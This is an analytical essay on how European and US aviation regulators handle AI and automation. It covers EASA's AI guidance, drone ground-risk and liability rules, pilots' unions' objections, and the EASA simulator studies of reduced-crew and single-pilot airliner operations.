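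Reliance also affects how much assurance EASA wants. Engineers already use AI tools to help with design and testing, and EASA suggests that a tool may need no qualification of its own if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified in proportion to the risk. The principle is sound, but it assumes that people keep checking equally carefully. An engineer who has reviewed 500 sets of test cases from an AI tool and found nothing wrong will probably read the next set less closely, much like a pilot whose autopilot has never failed. A company that claims the exemption should have to plant errors in the tool's output and show that its reviewers find them.

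The FAA is at an earlier stage. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and planned work but no requirements for designers to meet. It distinguishes learned AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service and would need a different approach to assurance. It proposes starting with low-risk uses and building on existing aviation standards. It also warns against personifying AI, since treating a system as a colleague can obscure which person is responsible for it. EASA's use of the term "human-AI teaming" is in some tension with that warning, although EASA keeps the human in charge at Level 2.

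The United States has gone further on the narrower subject of how safety analyses account for pilots. In December 2020, after the 737 MAX accidents, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It directed the FAA to require system safety assessments for significant design changes to airliners, and required those assessments to consider realistic pilot response times. Congress also ordered an expert review of the assumptions the FAA and manufacturers make about pilots. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can act on the flight controls without a command from the crew, and describe them in the crew's manuals, from which Boeing had omitted MCAS.

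This law addresses the assumption that failed on the 737 MAX more directly than any general duty to be trustworthy. Its effect still depends largely on how the FAA interprets "realistic". An engineer can learn little from an average response time about the slowest crew in a hundred, and the slowest crews are the most likely to crash. The provisions apply only to airliners, so a company that automates a Cessna Caravan does not have to meet them, even though its remote pilot may have less information than an airline crew.

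### Passengers and bystanders

Regulators protect passengers and residents, who do not operate the system, mainly by limiting harm and by arranging for someone to pay when it occurs. EASA's proposal adds an ethics-based assessment. Waller lists some of its objectives, which require designers to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias. For Level 2 systems, designers must also make sure that the system does not encourage attachment or addictive behaviour, manipulate its user, or have socially unacceptable characteristics. Waller's overview of the guidance also covers privacy, environmental impact and the loss of human skills.

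Most of these objectives protect the person using the system. Those on social acceptability and the environment address residents' interests, but social acceptability is hard to assess. An engineering team can measure a drone's noise, but it has no special authority to decide how much noise a suburb should put up with. The 2021 survey of city residents could give the team some idea of what people worry about, but not what the people under a particular route think.

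Ground-risk rules for drones are much more concrete. In Europe, a pilot flying a drone of up to 4 kg in the lowest-risk category must normally stay at least 30 metres from people not involved in the flight, and pilots of heavier drones must stay 150 metres from residential areas. In the United States, some small drones may fly over people if a collision would do no more harm than a rigid object delivering 11 or 25 foot-pounds of energy, depending on the drone's category.

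For riskier flights, European operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from an international group of aviation authorities. It weighs the drone's size and speed against the number of people below, and aims for no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. In simplified form, the expected number of deaths per flight hour is

D = c·ρ·A

where c is the number of crashes per flight hour, ρ is the number of people per square kilometre and A is the area in which a crash would kill. Suppose that A is 100 square metres, or 0.0001 square kilometres, and that everybody is outdoors. Over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, a crash would kill 0.1 people on average, so the drone may crash no more than once in 100,000 hours. Over farmland with ten people per square kilometre, it could crash once in 1,000 hours and still meet the target. The method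 rewards an operator for choosing an empty route, which is cheaper than building a better drone and protects people equally well.

It does less for the individual resident. Take a drone that just meets the suburban limit, flies at 60 km/h and would come down somewhere in a strip 100 metres wide. If 50 such flights a day pass over a resident who is always in her garden, her yearly chance of being killed is about

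18,250 × (10⁻⁵ / 60) × (0.0001 / 0.1) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶

or three in a million. With 500 flights a day it would be 30 in a million, although every flight would still meet the same target. She would need a limit on the total risk at her address, and perhaps a separate one on noise, because a target for each flight hour cannot stop either from accumulating.

Residents could learn from incident reports how often things go wrong. European law requires pilots, airlines and manufacturers, among others, to report significant safety occurrences, generally within 72 hours, and protects people who report honest mistakes. For drones that need no certificate or declaration, the duty applies only if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if a crewed aircraft is involved, so a small drone that falls into an empty garden may go unreported. The detailed European reports are also confidential. Confidentiality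 helps safety, because pilots who fear punishment report less, but it means residents must rely on officials to read the reports for them.

Liability law compensates people without requiring them to understand the technology. On international flights under the Montreal Convention, an airline must pay up to roughly $200,000 for a passenger's death or injury even if it was not at fault. It must also pay damages above that amount unless it can show that it was not negligent. People on the ground depend more on national law. In the United Kingdom, the Civil Aviation Act 1982 lets them recover for damage from an aircraft without proving negligence. The Act also stops them from suing for nuisance or trespass merely because an aircraft passes over at a reasonable height, so they usually cannot claim for noise.

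A new European directive on product liability should help people injured by software. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This would give someone hurt by a cargo drone a chance against a manufacturer that holds all the test data. Liability makes companies compensate victims and gives them a reason to prevent accidents. However, compensation cannot undo a death, and liability does not help residents judge beforehand whether a drone is safe.

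### A voice for other airspace users

Anyone can comment on a proposed European or American rule. Pilots who objected to the right-of-way provision in Part 108 got the FAA to ask for comments again. Their organisations have staff who read draft rules, but residents under a planned route are less likely to hear about a consultation before it closes.

EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the official plan for Europe's AI rules, lists the stakeholders the work will affect, including authorities, manufacturers, airlines and other aircraft operators, aircrew, controllers, maintenance and training organisations, aerodromes and ground handlers. The list ends in "etc." and does not mention passengers or people on the ground. A glider pilot would count as aircrew, but there is no separate entry for people who might meet an automated aircraft, the role in which she most needs protection.

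Equipment rules mostly impose duties on pilots of crewed aircraft. Since January 2023, pilots without an air traffic control service have had to make their aircraft electronically visible in U-space, the parts of European airspace that governments designate for digital services to manage drone traffic. They can use a conventional ADS-B transmitter, a cheaper low-power device or, in some cases, a mobile phone network. Service providers can then warn drone operators about them. This exchange is reasonable if pilots can choose cheap equipment and U-space remains small. The burden on them grows with each new designated area, so their best chance of influencing it may be when a government draws the boundaries.

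Regulation does less for private pilots who share airspace with drones. A transmitter makes them visible to a drone but does not tell them what the drone will do. EASA's human-factors guidance covers the end user, the person who works with the AI system, so it does not cover these pilots. A useful rule for them would require the designer of an automated aircraft to show that pilots of other aircraft can predict its avoidance manoeuvres. The designer could put ordinary private pilots in a simulator, have them encounter the aircraft from various directions, and ask them what it will do next. The designer could then add the wrong predictions to its simulated encounters and count the additional near collisions.

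### Where the European rules stand

None of NPA 2025-07 is binding yet. The consultation was due to end on 10 February 2026, according to 120magl, but it stayed open until March. Ryan reports that EASA had still not responded to the comments by 10 September.

The November proposal also lacks a link to the rules that aviation companies already follow. A second proposal will supply this, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the planned date. EASA lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks for amendment, including those covering airworthiness, airline operations, pilot and controller licences, drones and U-space. A designer will not know which AI requirements apply to a particular product until those amendments are in place.

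In June 2026 EASA published its third concept paper on AI and took comments until 12 August. EASA says this version covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human may be somewhere else or absent. An AI system that flew a cargo aircraft under remote monitoring would be at Level 3, which is outside the scope of the November proposal, so its designer would have guidance to discuss with EASA but no draft rule to satisfy.

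The AI Act's timetable has also changed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. These dates affect aviation only indirectly, because the Act leaves most aviation products to aviation law. Under Article 108, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The postponement therefore gives EASA more time to finish its second proposal without falling behind other industries. When manufacturers must comply will depend on when the aviation rules take effect.

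It is uncertain how soon the higher levels will matter. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050. This is a secondhand account, and companies are already testing aircraft that fly with a remote supervisor. If regulators wait for the first application to settle the rules, the first applicant's evidence may become the standard for everyone else.

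### Whether regulators should build trust

Regulators often describe trust as something to create. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, on the extra requirements that British certification would place on machine learning, lists "enabling trust by end users" among the challenges. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) dislike this language. In their joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, they consider it inappropriate to foster trust as a branding exercise and think that doing so would make AI systems less safe. They think trust should result from transparency, thorough certification, understanding and training.

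The pilots are right about the order of events. A campaign that persuaded remote pilots to trust their radar near the mountain ridge would increase the risk of collision, even if its claims were all true of open airspace. The pilots and EASA disagree less about this than their language suggests. EASA's documents mostly refer to trustworthiness, and EASA recognises that operators may trust AI too much as well as too little.

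They disagree more about authority. ECA and IFALPA want an AI system to offer the pilot options, never a fixed outcome, and to show how it selected them and how confident it is. The pilot would choose one or reject them all, and could override any automation that acts on the system's output. Halldale quotes ECA's warning against rules that would give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical contexts with current technology. EASA's Level 2 allows such authority, since the system can select and carry out actions under human oversight.

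For decisions that allow some time, such as choosing a route around a storm, the route-planning and icing experiments support the pilots' position. But if a list of options leaves out the best one, a pilot who is busy comparing the others may not think of it.

The rule fails when two crews have seconds to avoid each other and need coordinated commands. Today's resolution advisories come from equipment that does not use machine learning, so the associations' demand does not apply to it. But if a learned system ever did this job better, a ban on fixed outcomes would bar it from the one task where a command is plainly the right design. Similarly, an override that protects the crew from a faulty system also exposes the people in the other aircraft to a crew that is wrong, as at Überlingen. The position paper considers the pilot's authority over her own aircraft but says little about other pilots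 who depend on her to follow the command.

ECA and IFALPA also have a fair legal motive. They fear that if a pilot and an AI system share a decision, nobody will know who is liable, and pilots may start choosing whatever protects them in court. Pilots will have to explain themselves whether they overrule a correct system or follow a wrong one. The associations want an AI system to have no more authority or liability than any other aircraft system. They also want investigators to be able to reconstruct what the operator saw at any moment. That would be valuable however the question of authority is settled, because the pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the NASA simulator sincerely remembered warnings that had never appeared.

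The associations' most far-reaching demand is to exclude "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or trace, from aircraft, safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance. Taken literally, this would rule out most neural networks. The usual reply is that engineers can bound a system's behaviour without being able to explain it, by restricting where it operates, testing it and monitoring its output. The UK CAA document makes roughly this argument. It calls the black box a "typical criticism" of machine learning and treats the remaining opacity as a residual risk to mitigate. Safety risk mitigation is one of the four building blocks of the EASA framework it describes, along with learning assurance, explainability and an analysis of trustworthiness.

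The reply works when a simple program, such as a terrain monitor, can recognise a bad output, because the pilot and the regulator then do not need to know why the network proposed the path. It is much weaker for a camera that wrongly reports an empty sky. The sensible test is therefore whether something independent can catch a wrong answer in time. A system that passes may be acceptable even if it is opaque, and transparency may not be enough to justify accepting one that fails.

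Engineers and pilots also need different explanations. An engineer wants to know why the camera missed an aircraft so she can correct the data. A pilot needs to know when the camera is likely to miss one, and a sentence such as "unreliable within ten degrees of the sun" would help her more than a map of the network's internal activity. Honest statements of limits, backed by tests, could give the associations much of what they want from transparency. They have a stronger case for insisting on traceability in maintenance and accident investigation, where people have time to use it.

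Data collection could be the harder dispute. EASA wants companies to monitor AI systems throughout their service lives, which means recording what pilots do. ECA and IFALPA will accept this only if the professionals involved consent collectively, the data are protected from use in criminal or disciplinary proceedings, and those professionals share in any commercial value. An airline might find the last demand excessive. But if pilots think the records will be used against them, they will report less and may change how they fly because they are being monitored, and the regulator will lose the evidence that its approval depends on.

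### One safety case or several

A safety case sets out the assurance argument for a system and the evidence for it. EASA says that its themes, which range from AI assurance and human oversight to social acceptance, work best together rather than as separate checklists. That suggests a single safety case, but each group wants an answer to a different question.

| Group | What the evidence has to show | Evidence that would bear on it |
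|---|---|---|
| Operators | A trained person can notice a failure and correct it in time | Planted failures in a simulator, with a record of where people looked |
| Designers | The system performs as required in its stated conditions, and recognises when it leaves them | Analysis, independent test data and monitoring in service |
| Passengers | The flight is about as safe as a conventional one | The fleet's accident record and an independent review |
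| Bystanders | The total risk and noise at one address are tolerable | Crash rates combined with routes, timetables and population |
| Other airspace users | The aircraft will detect one like theirs and manoeuvre as they expect | Risk ratios for each type of traffic, and tests with outside pilots |

The best reason to keep one case is that these answers share assumptions. Suppose the designer of the automated Caravan calculates its collision risk assuming that the remote pilot responds to every traffic alert within ten seconds, while a colleague working on costs assumes that the pilot supervises five aircraft. If each aircraft needs her attention twice an hour for two minutes, four of them will occupy her for 16 minutes in every hour, and she will already be busy for about 27% of the alerts from the fifth. Two separate cases could each look sound while contradicting each other, but in a single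 case the person checking the collision figures would see the staffing plan.

A single conclusion about safety for all groups would be a mistake, because total expected deaths can fall even if some of the risk moves from people who chose it to people who did not. Averages also obscure the risk to the pilot of a glider that the system cannot detect.

The workable arrangement is to use one set of hazards, assumptions and test results to support a separate claim for each group, and to let someone outside the company challenge those claims. Regulators already do this for designers and operators, whose evidence they examine in detail. They do it less well for bystanders, whose claim should cover the risk in a particular place over a year as well as the risk per flight hour. They do it least well for pilots of other aircraft, whose expectations hardly anyone tests. To fill those gaps, a small company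 would need more simulator time and analysis, but it could reuse most of its existing material. It would also have to publish some of that material, because although a regulator can examine confidential data on residents' behalf, residents can't object to an assumption about their own street unless they can read it.

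## Reduced-crew flight decks, where the groups' demands conflict

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly an airliner alone for long stretches of a flight. A safety case for this would have to convince the remaining pilot, the passengers and the crews of other aircraft, and these groups have different reasons to accept or reject the same evidence.

In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots take off and land together, but during the cruise one flies alone while the other rests. The aim is to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights, many of which now carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can rest in turns. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the airliner from departure to arrival. European rules currently require two pilots for commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

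Pilots already spend short periods alone at the controls. European guidance on "controlled rest" lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, then take 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking control, so a colleague may be in sole charge for about 65 minutes. Today's safety record already includes these periods, and manufacturers are proposing to lengthen them. EASA commissioned a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to find out whether longer periods would be as safe as present operations. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the consortium's literature reviews, interviews, survey and two simulator trials.

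### What would have to replace the second pilot

| What the second pilot does | Possible replacement | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that a colleague is ill or asleep | Eye-tracking cameras, a button to press at intervals, visits by cabin crew | An instrument that detects every kind of incapacitation |
| Checks settings and decisions | Software that checks predictable tasks | A check on judgements, such as where to divert |
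| Shares the flying, radio and checklists | Text messages to controllers, prompted checklists, an autopilot that survives failures | Evidence that one pilot can cope with a fire or a complex failure |
| Takes over immediately | Automation that keeps the aircraft stable until the resting pilot is ready | A way to make someone alert immediately after sleep |
| Lets the other leave the seat | Shorter solo periods | A solution for urgent toilet breaks |

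A second pilot sets a high standard for detecting illness. In a 1971 study that simulated subtle incapacitation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. If cabin crew checked a lone pilot every 15 minutes, the average delay would be 7.5 minutes, five times as long. They might also miss a pilot who was confused but still talking, and a cargo flight may have no cabin crew. Software could look for illogical commands, but a pilot may have no reason to enter commands during cruise.

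Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation at about one in a million for airline pilots aged 55 to 65, without giving the period it covers. If this is a rate per flight hour, and if nobody taking over would be catastrophic, the chance p that the backup fails must satisfy

10⁻⁶ × p ≤ 10⁻⁹, so p ≤ 10⁻³

To support that figure with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 staged incapacitations without a failure. Sleep is a more common danger. In the consortium's survey of European pilots, fatigue was the impairment mentioned most often, and many respondents had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so.

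The resting pilot can only partly replace one who is awake. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act effectively for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time the resting pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask.

### Nine crews and a sick passenger

Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. On a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, one pilot from each crew flew alone while the cabin crew reported a passenger's illness in four calls over 35 minutes. Four pilots summoned their colleague after the first or second call. The other five waited until the fourth, when the passenger had a heart attack and a doctor asked for an immediate diversion.

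The lone pilots' median rating of mental demand was only 3 out of 10, though individual ratings ranged from 1 to 8.5. Those who called for help early tended to have less work. But some said they would have waited longer on a real flight, because waking a colleague disrupts the rest planned for later. The trial may therefore underestimate how long pilots would struggle alone before calling for help.

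A pilot who was alone on the flight deck chose to divert to Lisbon without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. The crew switched to Faro after the two pilots reviewed the options together. The final report cites this as an example of how vulnerable single-pilot decisions are, but the detailed results support this less clearly. The returning captain had also asked for directions to Lisbon, and a captain in another crew, who had also just returned, made Lisbon his first choice after missing a notice about it. No crew faced the same emergency with both pilots present throughout, so the trial cannot show how many errors happened because a pilot was alone.

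The procedure barred returning pilots from taking part for 15 minutes after being woken, but those in five of the nine crews entered data or joined in decisions sooner. The pilots had actually been waiting in a briefing room or coffee bar, so they had no grogginess to recover from. Real sleep might make a pilot more willing to wait, although people who have just woken tend to overestimate how well they can perform.

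### Five crews after a short night

Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, let the resting pilots sleep in an A320 simulator. They had planned for ten crews to fly two sessions each, but recruitment was difficult and only five crews took part, for one session each. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep.

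Four of the five lone pilots reported high fatigue, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The final report gives the fatigue figure as 80% of crews, which obscures how small the sample was. The pilots had to do without the coffee and food they would normally use to stay alert. The result shows that a lone pilot can become dangerously tired under bad conditions, but not how often this would happen in service.

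For three crews, the experimenters announced that the destination airport had closed, which meant waking the resting pilot, and started an engine fire three minutes later. These crews took an average of 1.2 minutes to release the first fire extinguisher, compared with 1.0 minutes for the two crews whose resting pilot had been awake for about an hour. The groups were too small for a statistical test, and the airport closure had brought the sleeper back to work before the fire began. One of the woken pilots considered himself unfit to act, so his colleague did both jobs. Another lone pilot worked more slowly to give his colleague time to wake up, and later wondered whether solo flying might encourage unsafe decisions of this kind.

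A manufacturer could cite the similar response times and low median workload, while a pilots' union could cite the fatigue and the pilot who was unfit to help. Both would be quoting the trials correctly, but 14 crews are too few to estimate an accident rate.

### EASA's conclusion and the response

The final report concludes that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for solo flying in the cruise. EASA accepts this for the current cockpit design and within the limits of the research. This is a weaker claim than saying that solo cruising is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they were developing to support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not assess how well these would work. That is a fair reason to withhold approval, but not to reject the idea permanently.

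The evidence on flying a whole trip with one pilot is even thinner. Both simulator trials concerned the cruise. The project's separate study of single-pilot flights, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck's *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (2025), is preliminary. If a lone pilot collapsed, the automation or someone on the ground would have to land the aircraft.

EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the pilots' alertness and guards against security threats. They would first have to show its benefits on ordinary two-pilot flights. Dubois, in *Daily Memo*, calls the study a change of heart by EASA, while EASA says it expected the result. The timing supports EASA's account. Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that EASA postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027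 to 2030 in January 2025, five months before it published the study.

The European Cockpit Association called the result a "clear validation" of pilots' concerns, though "not a final verdict", in a statement quoted in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The study supports its concerns about incapacitation and cross-checking because it found gaps in the evidence, but it did not measure an increase in accidents. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* says the unions were worried about jobs as well as safety. Manufacturers have a commercial interest too. They told the researchers that the automation already in cockpits makes long solo periods possible, and AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* says Airbus will probably continue its research.

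The two sides also disagree about what airlines would gain. In its position paper, the European Cockpit Association argues that the purpose is to extend the limits on pilots' flying hours. Rutten and colleagues assume that those limits will stay the same, so they expect costs for equipment and training but no significant savings. However, the definition in their annex describes operations in which "the flight time is extended" by rest in flight. The pilots' suspicion is reasonable, because airlines would have little reason to want the concept if the limits did not change.

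### The case for fewer pilots

EASA accepts in the outline of its rulemaking task that technology has made aircraft systems more resilient and supports pilots better. Some newer equipment acts without waiting for the crew. For example, the researchers assume that aircraft approved for solo cruising would automatically begin an emergency descent if the cabin lost pressure and automatically follow resolution advisories, which would also help the crews of other airliners.

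Solo cruising could also leave pilots better rested for landing. With three pilots and two on duty at a time, each can rest for a third of a ten-hour cruise, or 3 hours 20 minutes. With two pilots and one on duty, each could rest for five hours, less the time needed for waking and briefings. Suppose that 10% of a flight's accident risk arises in the cruise and 60% during approach and landing. If flying alone doubled the cruise risk, better rest would have to reduce the approach and landing risk by a sixth to compensate. That is possible, but Rutten and colleagues could not tell whether the pilots would be less tired overall. Each pilot would also spend about five hours alone.

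Where pilots are scarce, six could crew three long-haul flights instead of two. This saving might later cause a shortage of experienced pilots, because co-pilots learn by flying with captains. Pilots in the A320 trial feared that long solo periods would reduce this learning. Single-pilot operations would remove the co-pilot's position.

### The case for keeping two

Reducing human error is a poor reason to remove a pilot if the remaining pilot's errors then go uncorrected. Suppose a pilot makes 100 serious errors over some number of flights and a colleague catches 70, leaving 30 uncorrected. If new automation prevented half of the pilot's errors, a pilot flying alone would still leave 50 uncorrected. If a colleague were also there and still caught 70% of those 50, 15 would remain. Automation good enough to make solo flying acceptable would therefore probably make two-pilot flying safer still.

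However, nobody has established that a colleague catches 70%. Student pairs made about as many automation errors as students working alone, so the true share may be much lower for some kinds of error. Two pilots may contribute more when something happens that no designer anticipated. Software then has no written procedure to check a decision against, but two pilots can still divide the work and question each other's explanation of the problem.

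The security argument is about a pilot who intends harm. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Two-pilot rules did not prevent this, because the captain had left the cockpit briefly. Scheduled solo periods would leave every pilot on such flights alone at the controls for hours. An intruder or an unruly passenger could also keep the resting pilot from getting back in.

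A system that could take control from a malicious or unconscious pilot might make reduced-crew flights safer. But it would also have to be able to overrule a healthy pilot, and the pilots' associations demand that a human always be able to override the automation. If the system wrongly classified a pilot as incapacitated, it could take control while she was handling an emergency.

### Disagreements about facts and about risk

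Some of the disputes are factual, and airlines and manufacturers could investigate them by measuring how quickly a monitoring system detects illness, how many errors a colleague corrects, and whether pilots land better after two hours' sleep. EASA's plan to introduce the equipment on two-pilot flights would help, because airlines could record whether the second pilot or the system noticed each problem first. Serious illness is too rare for these flights to provide enough cases, so airlines and manufacturers would also need to stage some in simulators.

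Whether a reduced-crew flight is safe enough depends partly on which cockpit it is compared with, and better data would not settle that choice. EASA's standard is that it be as safe as current two-pilot operations. But if smart cockpits make two-pilot flights safer, a lone pilot could match the safety of two-pilot flights in 2025 and still be less safe than two pilots using the same equipment. Supporters of smaller crews can reasonably say that today's risk is already acceptable. Opponents can reply that an airline would be giving up an available safety improvement to save on salaries, while passengers bore most of the added risk.

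Passengers might accept this in return for cheaper fares, but they could choose only if airlines told them before they booked how many pilots would be awake. Residents under the route would have no choice. The lone pilot would share the passengers' danger, might be blamed for an error no colleague was there to catch, and could lose her job if she refused the roster.

EASA requires the companies proposing the change to show that it is safe, rather than requiring pilots or passengers to show that it is dangerous. This is fair to people who would bear the risk without being able to examine the equipment. However, if solo cruising with better-rested crews would prevent accidents, those accidents would continue while manufacturers gathered the evidence.
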